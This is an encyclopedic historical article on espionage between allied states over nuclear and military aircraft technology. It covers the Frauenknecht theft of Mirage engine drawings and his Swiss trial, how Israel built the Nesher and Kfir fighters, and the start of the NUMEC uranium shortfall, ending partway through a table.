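# Espionage among allies over nuclear and military aircraft technology

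## Suppliers, embargoes and the technology at stake

Espionage among allies occurs when one state covertly takes secrets or materials that a friendly state means to keep. Targets in nuclear weapons and military aircraft have included engine drawings, enriched uranium, uranium ore concentrate and centrifuge designs. Israel was the proven or suspected beneficiary in three of the best-known cases, all from the 1960s. A Swiss engineer sold Israel drawings of the Mirage fighter's engine. NUMEC, a nuclear fuel company in Pennsylvania, could not account for some uranium suited to bombs. In 1968, a cargo of 200 tons of uranium concentrate failed to reach its declared buyer, in what is known as Operation Plumbat. Later cases involve the United States, France, Pakistan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Indonesia.

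"Ally" is a loose term for these relationships. The United States and France are treaty partners in NATO. France was Israel's supplier but had no defence treaty with it, though it enjoyed "best ally" status there from 1948, according to *France and the June 1967 War* (2012), a chapter in a scholarly history of that war. Switzerland was a friendly neutral country whose relevant tie to France was a contract to build French fighters. These relationships have little in common legally, but they offer spies similar opportunities, because engineers, attachés and purchasing agents from a friendly country get access that a rival's would be denied, and their requests for tours or documents look like ordinary business.

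### Copying, diverting, buying and watching

Accounts of these affairs tend to use "theft" for four acts that differ in what the victim loses.

When someone copies a design, the original stays in place, so an inventory check will show nothing missing. The owner loses exclusivity but finds out only if somebody notices the copying or recognises the finished product.

Diversion is the secret removal of nuclear material from its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, counts removal "for purposes unknown" as diversion under its standard agreements, so its inspectors need not show where the material went. In principle, a plant's accounts should show that material is missing, but every plant that handles uranium in bulk loses some in pipes, filters and waste. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards (the accounting and inspection rules against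 diversion) lists hiding a theft among such unexplained losses as a known method of concealment.

A state can also buy what it wants through a false purchaser. The seller still gets its money but loses control over where the goods end up. It can be hard to tell whether a seller was deceived or knew the real buyer and kept quiet. In 1960 Argentina authorised the sale of six tons of yellowcake, the concentrate that uranium mines ship, to two West German firms. According to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013), an official of the Argentine atomic commission later acknowledged that it went to Israel. If the Argentine government knew that at the time, it was not deceived. It certainly knew its customer in 1963, when it agreed to sell Israel 80 to 100 tons directly and kept the deal secret from other governments.

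The remaining kind of espionage is monitoring what an ally is building. Canadian intelligence discovered the Argentine contract in the spring of 1964 and told the British. It hesitated to tell Washington, which had refused to share the results of an American inspection of Dimona, Israel's reactor in the Negev desert. British and American military attachés had photographed the site in 1960. *The Israeli Account* (McConnell and Higgins, 1986), a newspaper history of the CIA's dealings with Israeli intelligence, cites sources who said the CIA later sent instruments to Israel to test air, soil and water around the reactor. Stephen Millett, who handled those dealings for almost two decades, told McConnell and Higgins that everything between friendly services was "like a double-edged sword". Monitoring gives an ally warning or leverage, but it does not by itself provide a weapon, and evidence of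 it does not prove that the ally stole anything.

### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium with a much higher share of that isotope or plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces.

The plutonium route starts with yellowcake. A factory purifies it and turns it into fuel, and a reactor bombards the fuel with neutrons. Some of the uranium-238 atoms capture a neutron and decay in two steps into plutonium-239. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so the state doesn't have to enrich it. Israel took this route. Plutonium has been the main fuel of its weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel’s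 Uranium Processing and Enrichment*.

On the enrichment route, a plant raises the share of uranium-235, for example in fast-spinning centrifuges. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) at 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. This route needs no reactor or reprocessing plant, but the enrichment plant is very hard to build. A state that steals HEU does not need the plant, which is why missing HEU causes much more alarm than missing ore.

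The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each nuclear material to decide how small a loss its inspectors must be able to detect. This is roughly the amount at which the "possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, assuming the plants it needs already exist and work.

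| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

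About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and a thief could drive away with it in a car. Natural uranium containing the same amount of uranium-235 would require a truck to move and months of industrial work afterwards.

These figures are planning values for inspectors. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. The figures date only from the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, so dividing a loss from the 1960s by 25 kg applies a later standard.

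Yellowcake is also the material that inspectors watch least. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing, and the full procedures begin only once the uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Before that, a state must report little more than exports and imports for nuclear use. In the early 1960s even this system hardly existed. A reactor like Dimona needed a steady supply of uranium. Jacob Koop, an analyst at Canada's Defence Research Board, estimated in March 1964 that regular production of weapons plutonium would require 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year, and that the reactor could then yield enough for one or two devices annually by 1966. At that rate, the Argentine purchase would have lasted roughly four to six years.

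### Licensed production

Aircraft secrets can leak by a different route, licensed production, in which a local firm manufactures a foreign design with the owner's permission. Governments like the arrangement because it keeps jobs and repair skills at home. When Belgium ordered 106 Mirage 5 fighters from France's Dassault in 1968, the Belgian firm SABCA was to build all but the first of each version, and a factory in Liège made the engines. Israel's aircraft industry built the Fouga Magister, a French jet trainer, under an agreement with its manufacturer.

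An air force that buys finished aircraft receives manuals and spare parts. A licensee must receive everything a competent factory needs to make the product: the dimensions and tolerances of each part, the alloys, the heat treatments, the order of assembly and the tooling designs. A second full set of drawings is therefore held in another country, under that country's laws, by a firm whose staff and guards the original owner does not choose. The contract limits what the licensee may do with the drawings, but an employee can still carry them out of the building, as happened at Sulzer, the Swiss firm that made the Mirage engine under licence.

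### French help and the French embargoes

France was Israel's main arms supplier in the decade before the 1967 war. Israel published an arms inventory in January 1969, which the JTA news report *Israel Denounces Embargo Sees French Policy Approaching That of Its Enemies* reproduces. It lists Ouragan, Mystère and Super Mystère fighters, Vautour bombers, transports, helicopters, light armour and anti-tank missiles. Apart from American Skyhawks, nearly the whole air force was French.

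France's nuclear help to Israel was secret. David Ben-Gurion, back as prime minister in 1955, asked Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, to find out whether Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. The chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission favoured self-reliance, but Peres wanted a foreign supplier who would sell the most complete package possible, and he found one in France (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*). In September 1956 the two countries' atomic commissions agreed on a small research reactor. France, Britain and Israel then attacked Egypt together in the Suez campaign, which drew Soviet nuclear threats. Within a year the plan had grown from a small reactor to a large plutonium producer, comparable to one of France's own at Marcoule. Peres concluded the deal in October 1957; Cohen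 and Burr give both the 3rd and the 30th as the date. The French prime minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, had signed his letter of approval on 1 October, the day he was voted out of office, and backdated it by a day, according to the Center for Israel Education.

Friendly governments hid nuclear supplies from one another. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water that Britain had bought earlier and no longer needed. The heavy water was shipped directly from Britain to Israel, and Britain did not tell the United States. Cohen and Burr argue that Israel's secrecy was aimed above all at the United States, the government most likely to press France into cancelling its help. Israel also hid an underground reprocessing plant of French design at Dimona. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, date the plant's completion to 1965, the first weapons-grade plutonium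 to 1966, and the assembly of two or three devices to the eve of the June 1967 war. American scientists toured Dimona in each of those three years and reported no sign of weapons work.

France reduced its support well before ending it. Apparently in the spring of 1963, the French foreign ministry cut off uranium for Dimona and told Israel that restrictions would continue until it agreed to buy only from France. When Israel tried to get uranium without safeguards from Gabon, a former French colony, France bought it up first. These restrictions led Israel to look for yellowcake elsewhere, four years before any embargo on aircraft.

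The aircraft at issue was the Mirage 5. Israel had asked Dassault for a cheaper version of the Mirage III for clear desert skies, without radar and with more fuel, and ordered 50 in September 1966. President Charles de Gaulle embargoed them in June 1967, the month of the Six-Day War. Dassault kept building the aircraft, and Israel finished paying for them in the spring of 1968. JTA's *French Government Refuses to Lift Embargo on Jet Fighters for Israel* includes a report that only de Gaulle's veto kept an Israeli deputy minister from obtaining the jets during talks in Paris, so his ministers may have been less firm than he was.

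This first embargo exempted helicopters and spare parts for the French aircraft that Israel already flew, and *France and the June 1967 War* calls it ineffective until 1969. Israeli forces raided Beirut airport on 28 December 1968, and de Gaulle responded by banning the supply of all arms and spare parts to Israel. The ban took effect on 4 January 1969, according to JTA's *See French Embargo on War Materiel As Move to Weaken Israel* (1969). The 50 fighters stayed in France. Inspectors from the Agency for the Control of Armaments, a West European body, found that France had left Mirage 5s for Israel out of its declarations, and the agency's *Note for General Gombeaud on the number of aircraft manufactured by France* (1970) attributes their non-delivery to the embargo.

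By January 1969, Israel had stockpiled parts, could make most of what it needed in its own factories, and expected 50 Phantom jets from the United States. But it still had strong reason to want the drawings, because it was flying French aircraft that France would no longer support and had paid for 50 more that it could not collect.

### LAKAM

By then LAKAM, Israel's organisation for such work, was more than ten years old. The bureau, whose name is a Hebrew acronym for the Science Liaison Bureau, dates from 1957, the year of the Dimona agreement. The wiki Powerbase names Peres as its founder and Binyamin Blumberg, an officer of the internal security service Shin Bet, as its first head. A wiki is weak evidence for the claim about Peres, but the claim is plausible because he was running the reactor project and LAKAM's first job was to obtain technology for it. The bureau also guarded the project's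 secrets and ran front companies to buy components. Pike (1997) notes in *Lekem* that it collected from open as well as covert sources, so much of its work may have been ordinary research, such as reading journals and attending conferences.

LAKAM operated in friendly Western countries because they had the technology and Israelis were welcome there. A secret CIA survey of March 1979 lists "scientific intelligence in the US and other developed countries" as the third of Israel's main intelligence targets, after the Arab states and secret American policy on Israel. Iranian students took the survey from the US embassy in Tehran, and CounterSpy's *What Begin and Reagan Didn't Want You to Know* (1982) reprinted it. A former Israeli intelligence official, quoted in JTA's *CIA Report Termed a Cheap Invention* (1982), thought it "highly unlikely" that the CIA would have sent such a sensitive paper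 to Tehran. McConnell and Higgins, who interviewed dozens of current and former American officials a few years later, treated the survey as genuine. Even if it is, the survey is evidence about Israel's general priorities and not about LAKAM, since its list of the services on Israel's intelligence coordinating committee includes no scientific bureau.

FBI files contain the better evidence of LAKAM's methods in the United States. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified records, describes reports of contacts between NUMEC's president and Israeli officials thought to belong to LAKAM. Some of these officials worked in the science attaché's office at the Israeli embassy in Washington, and a science attaché had a routine reason to visit laboratories and factories.

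## The Mirage engine drawings and the fighters Israel built

In September 1969 Swiss police arrested Alfred Frauenknecht, an engineer at the Sulzer works in Winterthur, for selling Israel the manufacturing documents for the Mirage fighter's engine. He confessed, and a court convicted him in April 1971. Of the three best-known cases from the 1960s, only this one led to a conviction. It is less clear how much the theft contributed to the fighters Israel built. Between 1971 and 1974 Israel's aircraft industry delivered 61 Neshers, which were near-copies of the Mirage 5, and then about 220 Kfirs, which combined the Mirage airframe with an American engine. The Winterthur documents concerned an engine, and the first Nesher flew too soon after the theft for stolen drawings to explain it, although popular histories often trace both fighters to those documents.

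### Why a Swiss firm held French engine drawings

Switzerland took nearly two years to settle on the Mirage. In October 1959 a military working group recommended acquiring the French fighter under licence. The following February, the cabinet asked the national defence commission to reconsider in favour of Sweden's Draken for reasons of integration policy, but the commission refused on military grounds. After also considering an American design, it confirmed in July 1960 both the Mirage and its manufacture in Switzerland. Parliament voted 871 million francs in June 1961, including 827.9 million for 100 Mirages. The contracts with Dassault date from 25 July. This chronology comes from the Feuille fédérale's *Rapport présenté aux chambres fédérales par les commissions* (1964), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into the programme's costs. In April 1964 the government had asked parliament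 for another 576 million francs. The order then shrank from 100 aircraft to 57, according to the Swiss periodical Domaine Public (1972).

Press reports of the theft from 1969 describe plans for the engine of the Mirage III S, while reports from the trial mention the Mirage III C. Both names probably refer to one programme. According to the inquiry, the Swiss had set out to buy the III C, the version Israel flew, but by April 1961 the cabinet was asking parliament for the III S, a Swiss variant.

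Sulzer built the engine for the Swiss Mirages, the Atar, which was a design of the French firm SNECMA. A group of former BMW engineers developed it after the Second World War at Rickenbach, near Lindau in France's occupation zone, and its name abbreviates the French title of their workshop. Reporters covering the case wrote that Dassault had granted Sulzer its licence, but Dassault made the aircraft and SNECMA the engine, so the right to use the engine drawings probably came from SNECMA. They may have assumed that the Dassault contracts covered the engine too.

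Sulzer had the full production file because it was a licensed manufacturer. Israel had bought finished aircraft, so it did not have the file. An engine is especially hard to copy without one. Turbine blades spin in gas hot enough to weaken most steels, and whether a blade lasts depends on details of its alloy and treatment that a mechanic can't easily determine by examining a finished part.

Israel had no lawful way to buy engines from Sulzer either. In March 1970, six months after the arrest in Winterthur, Swiss foreign minister Pierre Graber told parliament that a total ban on exporting war material to the Middle East, or moving it through Switzerland, had existed for many years and was strictly observed. The ban he described concerned goods, while the theft had involved documents. His speech appeared in print in 2014 as *Interpellation Chevallaz. Katastrophe von Würenlingen*.

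### How the papers left Winterthur

Most of the firm information about the operation comes from Hans Walder, the Swiss attorney general, who made the charges public on 26 September 1969, three days after the arrest. Frauenknecht was then 43 and headed a technical department at Sulzer. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report of Walder's statement, Frauenknecht had given the Israelis detailed plans, models and tooling instructions for the engine. They began receiving the material in autumn 1968 and paid him $200,000. According to a later dispatch from the agency, he packed it in 20 crates and smuggled it across the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany.

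At his trial Frauenknecht admitted to selling some 200,000 secret documents. They weighed more than two tons and filled 20 large cases, according to *Mirage Plans* (1971), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. These figures are plausible together, since they imply that each document weighed about ten grams, as much as two sheets of typing paper or one sheet twice that size. Each case would have held about 10,000 documents and weighed about 100 kg. He was evidently moving paper rather than microfilm, and he needed a vehicle and probably a helper. Prosecutors charged his cousin Josef, a 38-year-old chauffeur, with complicity, but the court acquitted him.

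It is unclear whether Frauenknecht offered the drawings or the Israelis asked for them. The Swiss expulsion order linked him both to the serving Israeli military attaché, Colonel Zvi Alon, and to Alon's predecessor, so the contact probably began under one officer and continued under the next. Both countries flew the Mirage III, which gave Israeli officers an ordinary reason to talk to a Swiss engine specialist. Frauenknecht was not Jewish, but he said he felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people after the 1967 war, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel*. The Soviet Union was then rebuilding Egypt's forces, while France was withholding arms from Israel.

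Later popular books on Israeli intelligence fill the gaps with detail. Their best-known story explains how two tons of secret paper could leave a factory without anyone missing it. In the usual version, Sulzer no longer needed the drawings and meant to burn them, and Frauenknecht, who was in charge of the job, sent worthless paper to the incinerator instead. This is plausible. Parliament cut the programme by almost half after Sulzer had tooled up for it, so the firm may well have had surplus drawings, and once it had recorded them as burned, nobody would have looked for them. But the story does not account for the models on Walder's list, which nobody could have replaced with scrap paper. Neither Walder's statement, as the agencies reported it, nor the dispatches from the trial mention an incinerator or a swap.

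The discovery of the theft is just as poorly documented. In some popular versions, a crate was left behind in a warehouse near the border, and the warehouse's owners alerted the police. The reports from 1969 record the arrest and the confession but do not explain why the police suspected him. It is therefore unclear whether Sulzer's own controls would ever have caught him. The deliveries had been running for up to a year by the time he was arrested.

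Retellings have also exaggerated what he took. According to LittleSis' *Dassault Mirage Jet Fighter and Mossad have/had a generic relationship*, an entry on a website that catalogues ties between people and organisations, a carton of documents containing the full plans for a Mirage 5 reached the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, less than a year after the 1967 embargo. In Walder's account, however, the deliveries began more than a year after the embargo, filled 20 crates and concerned an engine rather than the whole aircraft. The Swiss order also named two military attachés, not Mossad.

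### The trial in Lausanne

Five judges of the Federal Tribunal heard the case in Lausanne in the third week of April 1971. Frauenknecht did not dispute that he had sold the plans, so the two sides argued about the law, the harm and his reasons. The federal prosecutor, Jacob Muller, asked for seven years at hard labour if the court found treason under the military penal code, and six if it found only the lesser offence of passing military and economic information. The maximum was 20 years.

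Muller argued that the espionage had harmed Switzerland because the country would in future have "great difficulty" obtaining modern weapons, technical know-how or licences to build aircraft, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. The secrets belonged to French companies, so Switzerland stood to lose its reputation for keeping other people's drawings safe. Ernst Bucher, for the defence, replied that Swiss interests had suffered no harm, because many countries that flew the Mirage or built it under licence already knew the information.

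Bucher's point has some merit, since Belgium had also arranged for a local factory to make its Mirage engines. But a licensee promises to keep the production file confidential, and Israel's willingness to pay $200,000 is good evidence that the file was not freely available.

A second defence lawyer, Manfred Kuhn, asked for an outright acquittal. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, he argued that the duty to assist a person in danger overrides other considerations and applies to states as well as individuals. Kuhn said Frauenknecht had believed Israel was in danger because de Gaulle's embargo had denied it the 50 Mirages it had bought. But people who break a law to rescue somebody usually have to show that no lawful help was available, and by the winter of 1968–69 Israel was expecting 50 Phantoms from the United States. Under Kuhn's principle, any engineer with access to secret drawings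 could also decide which foreign state deserved them.

Swiss judges had heard a similar argument before, in the trial of two alleged Israeli agents, Ben-Gal and Joklik. The court heard praise for Ben-Gal's love of Israel and fear for its security, but it did not accept these as a defence and imposed prison terms. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Court Throws Spotlight on Nasser Threat to Destroy Israel* quotes the court's president as saying that "this tribunal has a conscience" but that the country's basic principle is political neutrality.

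On Friday 23 April the court found Frauenknecht guilty of economic espionage and treason and sentenced him to four and a half years at hard labour. It also took away his civil rights for two years and recommended that the army expel him. The judges found that greed had not driven him, but that he had nevertheless been interested in becoming rich, in the words of the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

Reports of the payment differ by a factor of ten. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's account of the verdict gives 860,000 francs, or $200,000, while The Press gives 85,000 francs, or about $18,000. A dollar cost about 4.3 francs in April 1971, so 860,000 francs comes to $200,000, the sum that Walder had announced in 1969 and that the Los Angeles Times repeated in its obituary. The Press's conversion is slightly off, since 85,000 francs would have been nearly $20,000. Somebody probably dropped a zero from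 850,000, and an editor then converted the wrong number. The larger figure, which works out at about a dollar a document, is almost certainly right.

The authorities confiscated all the money Frauenknecht had received. After the verdict, Kuhn told a reporter he hoped Israel and world Jewry would help Frauenknecht and his wife.

Frauenknecht's sentence was well below what the prosecutor had asked for and less than a quarter of the maximum. Six years later a Swiss military court sentenced Jean-Louis Jeanmaire, a brigadier who had passed defence secrets to Soviet diplomats, to 18 years. According to Swissinfo, this was the harshest peacetime espionage sentence any Swiss citizen had received. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between spying for a friend and spying for an adversary. But Jeanmaire was a senior officer who, according to a government report, had betrayed Switzerland's own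 mobilisation plans over a period of years, while Frauenknecht was a civilian engineer who sold the design of a French engine. A court could reasonably have treated them differently even if both had worked for the same country.

### What Switzerland did about Israel

The Swiss government made no diplomatic approach to Israel in the first days after Walder's announcement, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. On 6 October, less than two weeks after the arrest, it sent Israel a note accusing Colonel Alon of involvement, and it expelled him.

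Israel denied the charges. Gideon Rafael, the director general of its foreign ministry, gave the Swiss ambassador a reply that called them "unwarranted" and regretted the expulsion. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Tells Swiss Charges Against Aide in Alleged Jet Plans Theft Are Unwarranted*, an Israeli spokesman says the government knew of nothing its embassy staff had done against Swiss security, which its staff had to respect at all times.

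No court tested the accusation against Alon, because a state can normally do little more than expel an accredited diplomat it suspects. The verdict proves that Frauenknecht sold the documents to Israel, but the evidence for the role of particular Israeli officials comes from his confession and the Swiss government's assessment. The operation matched LAKAM's job of collecting technical intelligence, and later accounts attribute it to that agency, but neither Walder's reported statement nor the expulsion order named LAKAM.

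Expelling the attaché seems to have been the main penalty, and relations stayed warm. In February 1970 an explosion destroyed a Swissair airliner near Würenlingen, and Switzerland responded with security measures that Arab governments called discriminatory. They complained, among other things, that Switzerland had not reimposed visas on Israelis. In his speech that March, Graber defended the decision and recalled the "almost unanimous" sympathy of the Swiss people for Israel after the 1967 war. The Würenlingen explosion, and an Arab attack on an Israeli airliner at Zurich's Kloten airport in February 1969, worried the Swiss public more than the engine drawings did.

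The espionage also harmed France, because French companies owned the designs. The reports of the arrest and trial mention no French protest. By the beginning of 1969 France had banned all arms and spare parts for Israel, so it had little left to withhold.

### Where the Nesher came from

About two weeks after the verdict, Israel's air force began to receive the Nesher, the fighter that the drawings supposedly made possible. First known as the Ra'am A, it had a Mirage 5 airframe and an Atar engine. Israel added its own electronics, a British ejection seat and fittings for a wider range of air-to-air missiles. Dassault had never officially licensed Israel to build it.

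Writers offer four explanations of how Israel did this. The official Israeli account is that Israel already had a complete set of drawings before the embargo. The most popular explanation is that Israel used the papers from Sulzer. A third is that Dassault quietly supplied tools and parts, and the fourth is that France shipped complete aircraft in crates. MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), an article on an aviation enthusiasts' site, describes the first three and calls them unreconciled. The dates rule out some possibilities but do not settle the question.

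| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1967 | France embargoes the 50 Mirage 5s |
| January 1968 | Dassault allegedly sells a manufacturing licence through an American firm |
| Autumn 1968 | The first papers from Sulzer reach Israeli agents |
| January 1969 | France bans all arms and spare parts for Israel |
| 1969 | Israel Aircraft Industries starts manufacturing work |
| September 1969 | Probable first flight of the Nesher; arrest of Frauenknecht |
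| May 1971 | First delivery to the Israeli air force |
| June 1973 | First flight of the Kfir prototype |
| February 1974 | Last Nesher delivery |
| 1975 | The Kfir enters service |

Published accounts disagree about whether the Nesher first flew in September 1969 or September 1971. Accounts that differ on this agree that the air force received its first aircraft in May 1971, and if they are right, the later date is impossible. September 1969 is more plausible, although it is oddly close to the start of manufacturing.

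If the Nesher did fly in September 1969, the Sulzer papers cannot have been the source of that first aircraft, because they had been arriving for a year at most. In that time Israel would have had to translate and sort the documents, make or buy the tools, find the alloys, and build and test an engine. It would also have needed an airframe, and the engine papers contained almost nothing about that. Switzerland, with a licence and Dassault's cooperation, took some 15 months from signing the contracts just to receive a mock-up and fix the technical definition of its own version. Fitting new American electronics complicated the Swiss programme, so the comparison isn't exact, but Israel would still have had to work several times faster with less help. The prototype more likely flew with a French-built Atar from the stock that Israel held for its existing Mirages.

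The official claim of a complete set of drawings concerns the airframe. It has some support from David Ivry, a retired commander of the Israeli air force, who has cast doubt on the story that the blueprints were stolen. According to MiGFlug, he points to how closely the two countries' engineers worked together to give the Mirage its ability to attack ground targets. The Mirage 5 existed because Israel had asked for it, so Israeli engineers would have seen many design documents in the course of their work. But working on some of the aircraft's features does not mean they had the dimensions of every part.

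The official wording is also consistent with the theft. France imposed two embargoes, and a statement that Israel had the drawings "before the embargo" could refer to either. Papers that reached Israeli agents in autumn 1968 arrived after the embargo of June 1967 but before the much wider one of January 1969. An Israeli official could therefore have made the statement truthfully when Israel already had some of Frauenknecht's crates. This wording would have suited everyone, since nobody had to admit to a spy in Switzerland or to any help from France.

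Aviation writers Doug Dildy and Pablo Calcaterra are the main source for the theory that Dassault helped. They write that a consortium of Israel Aircraft Industries and the American company North American Rockwell bought a manufacturing licence in January 1968, and that Dassault used this channel to send jigs, fixtures and a large quantity of airframe parts. Jigs hold parts in position during assembly, and a factory that receives them can skip much of the slowest work of starting production. Some versions add that the first airframes came from France without engines, electronics, weapons or ejection seats. MiGFlug also cites an unnamed retired executive of Israel Aircraft Industries for the description "build-to-print agreement". The term means that a factory makes a product exactly to drawings supplied by someone else, and the word "agreement" implies that the supplier consented.

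This explanation fits the dates best. The first flight came twenty months after the supposed licence, a reasonable time for assembling an aircraft from supplied parts. Dassault also had a motive, because it had designed an aircraft for Israel that the French government would not let it deliver. The embargo left room for such an arrangement. Until January 1969 it exempted spare parts for the French aircraft Israel already flew, and components for a closely related Mirage might have been shipped as spares. Israel finished paying for its 50 undelivered fighters in spring 1968, a few months after the alleged licence. It may have been keeping its side of the contract in the hope of delivery, but the payments would also make sense if it was getting something in return.

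The theory that Dassault helped lacks documentary evidence. MiGFlug quotes no contract, although a licence involving three companies in three countries should have produced one. Dassault's help fits the known facts but remains an allegation until someone produces the contract.

A further version of the story holds that the French air force sent Israel 50 complete Mirage 5s, dismantled and in crates, and took over the 50 embargoed ones. The story probably seemed more believable because Israel had ordered 50 single-seat fighters and built 51. But Israel also built ten two-seat trainers, while the original order had included only two. Deliveries ran from May 1971 to February 1974, an average of fewer than two aircraft a month, which suggests production in a small factory rather than the reassembly of 50 finished fighters. In 1970 the Western European inspectors who checked French arms production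 still said that Israel's Mirages had not been delivered because of the embargo.

In January 1970 South Africa's ambassador in Cologne reported on a meeting with a representative of the German aircraft firm Dornier. According to an abstract in the University of Maryland's digital archive, the meeting was about South Africa possibly buying Mirages for re-export to Israel. Someone at the time therefore thought Israel might want complete Mirages through a third country, but the report does not show that a purchase took place. If anything, it counts against the claim that France secretly sent Israel the aircraft in crates, since Israel would then have had less need of South Africa.

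### What the stolen drawings contributed

The two best-supported explanations are compatible. If Dassault supplied drawings, tools and perhaps bare airframes, Israel still needed engines, and Sulzer's file covered those. Dildy and Calcaterra combine the two explanations, holding that Israel learned to make its own Atars from the Swiss blueprints and from engines it already owned, which its engineers could take apart and measure.

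On this reading, the theft mattered for the production run and hardly at all for the prototype. Two and a half years passed between the first crates of drawings and the first Nesher delivery, long enough for a capable industry to start producing an engine from full instructions. Each of the 61 Neshers needed an engine, and the air force also needed spares. The older Mirages needed parts too, which France would no longer sell after January 1969. Even if Israel had built no new fighters, the drawings would have helped it keep the existing ones flying. That may have been the more urgent reason for wanting them in autumn 1968, when the fate of the 50 undelivered aircraft was still being negotiated.

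The number of Atars Israel made is not well documented, nor is how closely it followed the Swiss papers. Israel could have reverse-engineered the engine without them, though more slowly and with more failures on the test stand. It might also have discreetly bought engines or parts from the same French sources that allegedly supplied the airframes. The theft therefore probably saved time on one major component, and the popular claim that it gave Israel a fighter is much too strong.

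That advantage lasted at most until the Kfir, which used an American engine. Israel began to receive American F-4 Phantoms in 1969, along with a licence to build their engine, General Electric's J79. With its afterburner on, the Kfir's version produced 79.6 kilonewtons of thrust, nearly a third more than the roughly 61 kilonewtons of the Nesher's Atar. The Kfir prototype flew with the J79 in June 1973, and the type entered service in 1975.

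Swapping the engine meant rebuilding much of the aircraft around it. According to MiGFlug, Israeli engineers shortened and widened the rear fuselage, enlarged the air intakes, added an inlet at the base of the tail fin to cool the afterburner, and wrapped the engine in a titanium heat shield. A later version, the C2, gained small foreplanes above the intakes that improved its handling at low speed. "The engine determines the aircraft," said Ivry, who considered the result an entirely new aircraft. He was speaking as a proud commander, and the Kfir's wing and general layout still came from Dassault. The Atar drawings from Winterthur contributed to the Kfir only indirectly, through what Israel's factories had learned about making a supersonic fighter when they built the Nesher.

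The stolen engine file was therefore useful for building new Israeli aircraft for about four years, from the first Nesher deliveries to the arrival of the Kfir. That period included the war of October 1973, in which Nesher pilots' own claims add up to more than a hundred kills. If Israel had waited for the J79, it would have fought that war with fewer fighters, though it would still have had its Phantoms.

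The two engines also left Israel with different obligations. Israel refurbished most of its surviving Neshers and sold 39 to Argentina as Daggers, 26 in 1978 and 13 in 1980. The J79 was an American design that Israel built under licence, so every Kfir export needed US State Department approval. The Carter administration twice refused to allow sales to Ecuador, which ended a deal for 24 aircraft worth around $150 million. The Reagan administration approved a smaller sale in 1981.

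## How uranium went missing at the NUMEC plant

The NUMEC case began with an accounting shortfall. In November 1965 a survey team from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, checked the records of NUMEC's fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. It compared the uranium the plant had received since opening with what it had shipped and what it still held. The plant was 178 kg of uranium-235 short, and the team could explain less than half of that. American investigators later spent years trying to determine whether the rest had gone to Israel. The answer depends on how such a plant loses uranium in normal work and how accurately those losses could be measured.

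### A private plant working with government uranium

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist, founded the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in 1957. He had worked at the Bettis Laboratory on the reactor for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and on fuel for the early power station at Shippingport. Apollo Industries invested in the new firm. According to Mattson, Apollo's heads were Morton Chatkin, Ivan Novick and David Lowenthal, and Shapiro was one of Lowenthal's partners. Lowenthal had helped to resettle Holocaust survivors in Israel, and Novick later led the Zionist Organization of America. These ties suggested a possible motive to investigators, but they don't explain how uranium could have left the plant.

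NUMEC received enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants produce. Its workers converted this into oxides or carbides and made fuel for naval, commercial and research reactors. They also recovered uranium from scrap, both NUMEC's own and other companies'. The plant could not make uranium metal, according to a General Accounting Office audit (GAO 1967), so a thief would have needed some weeks of chemical work to make the stolen compounds usable in a bomb.

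Until 1964 the US government owned all the enriched uranium in the country. NUMEC held its uranium under leases and contracts, often for many customers at once, and had to return or pay for whatever it did not deliver as product, including small amounts stuck in filters.

### The inventory difference

Powder settles in ducts and glove boxes, solution clings to the insides of tanks and pipes, and a little uranium leaves with waste water, exhaust air and work clothes. Accountants at such a plant therefore compare what the books say should be there with what a physical inventory finds:

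inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − known losses − closing inventory

The AEC's survey team traced NUMEC's uranium-235 from 1957, when the plant started with none. By 31 October 1965, NUMEC had received 14,693 kg and shipped 13,993 kg, and it held 522 kg. The other 178 kg was missing, and the AEC called it "material unaccounted for".

14,693 − 13,993 − 522 = 178 kg

NUMEC had reported losses of only 149 kg. The team then estimated how much had left by routes it could identify.

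| Known loss | Uranium-235 | How the team estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste discharged | 58.0 kg | Samples from the waste tanks |
| Exhaust air | 14.0 kg | An average reading applied to 118 stacks and three fans |
| Laundry, shoe covers and dust carried out | 5.0 kg | The loss rate at a government plant in Oak Ridge |
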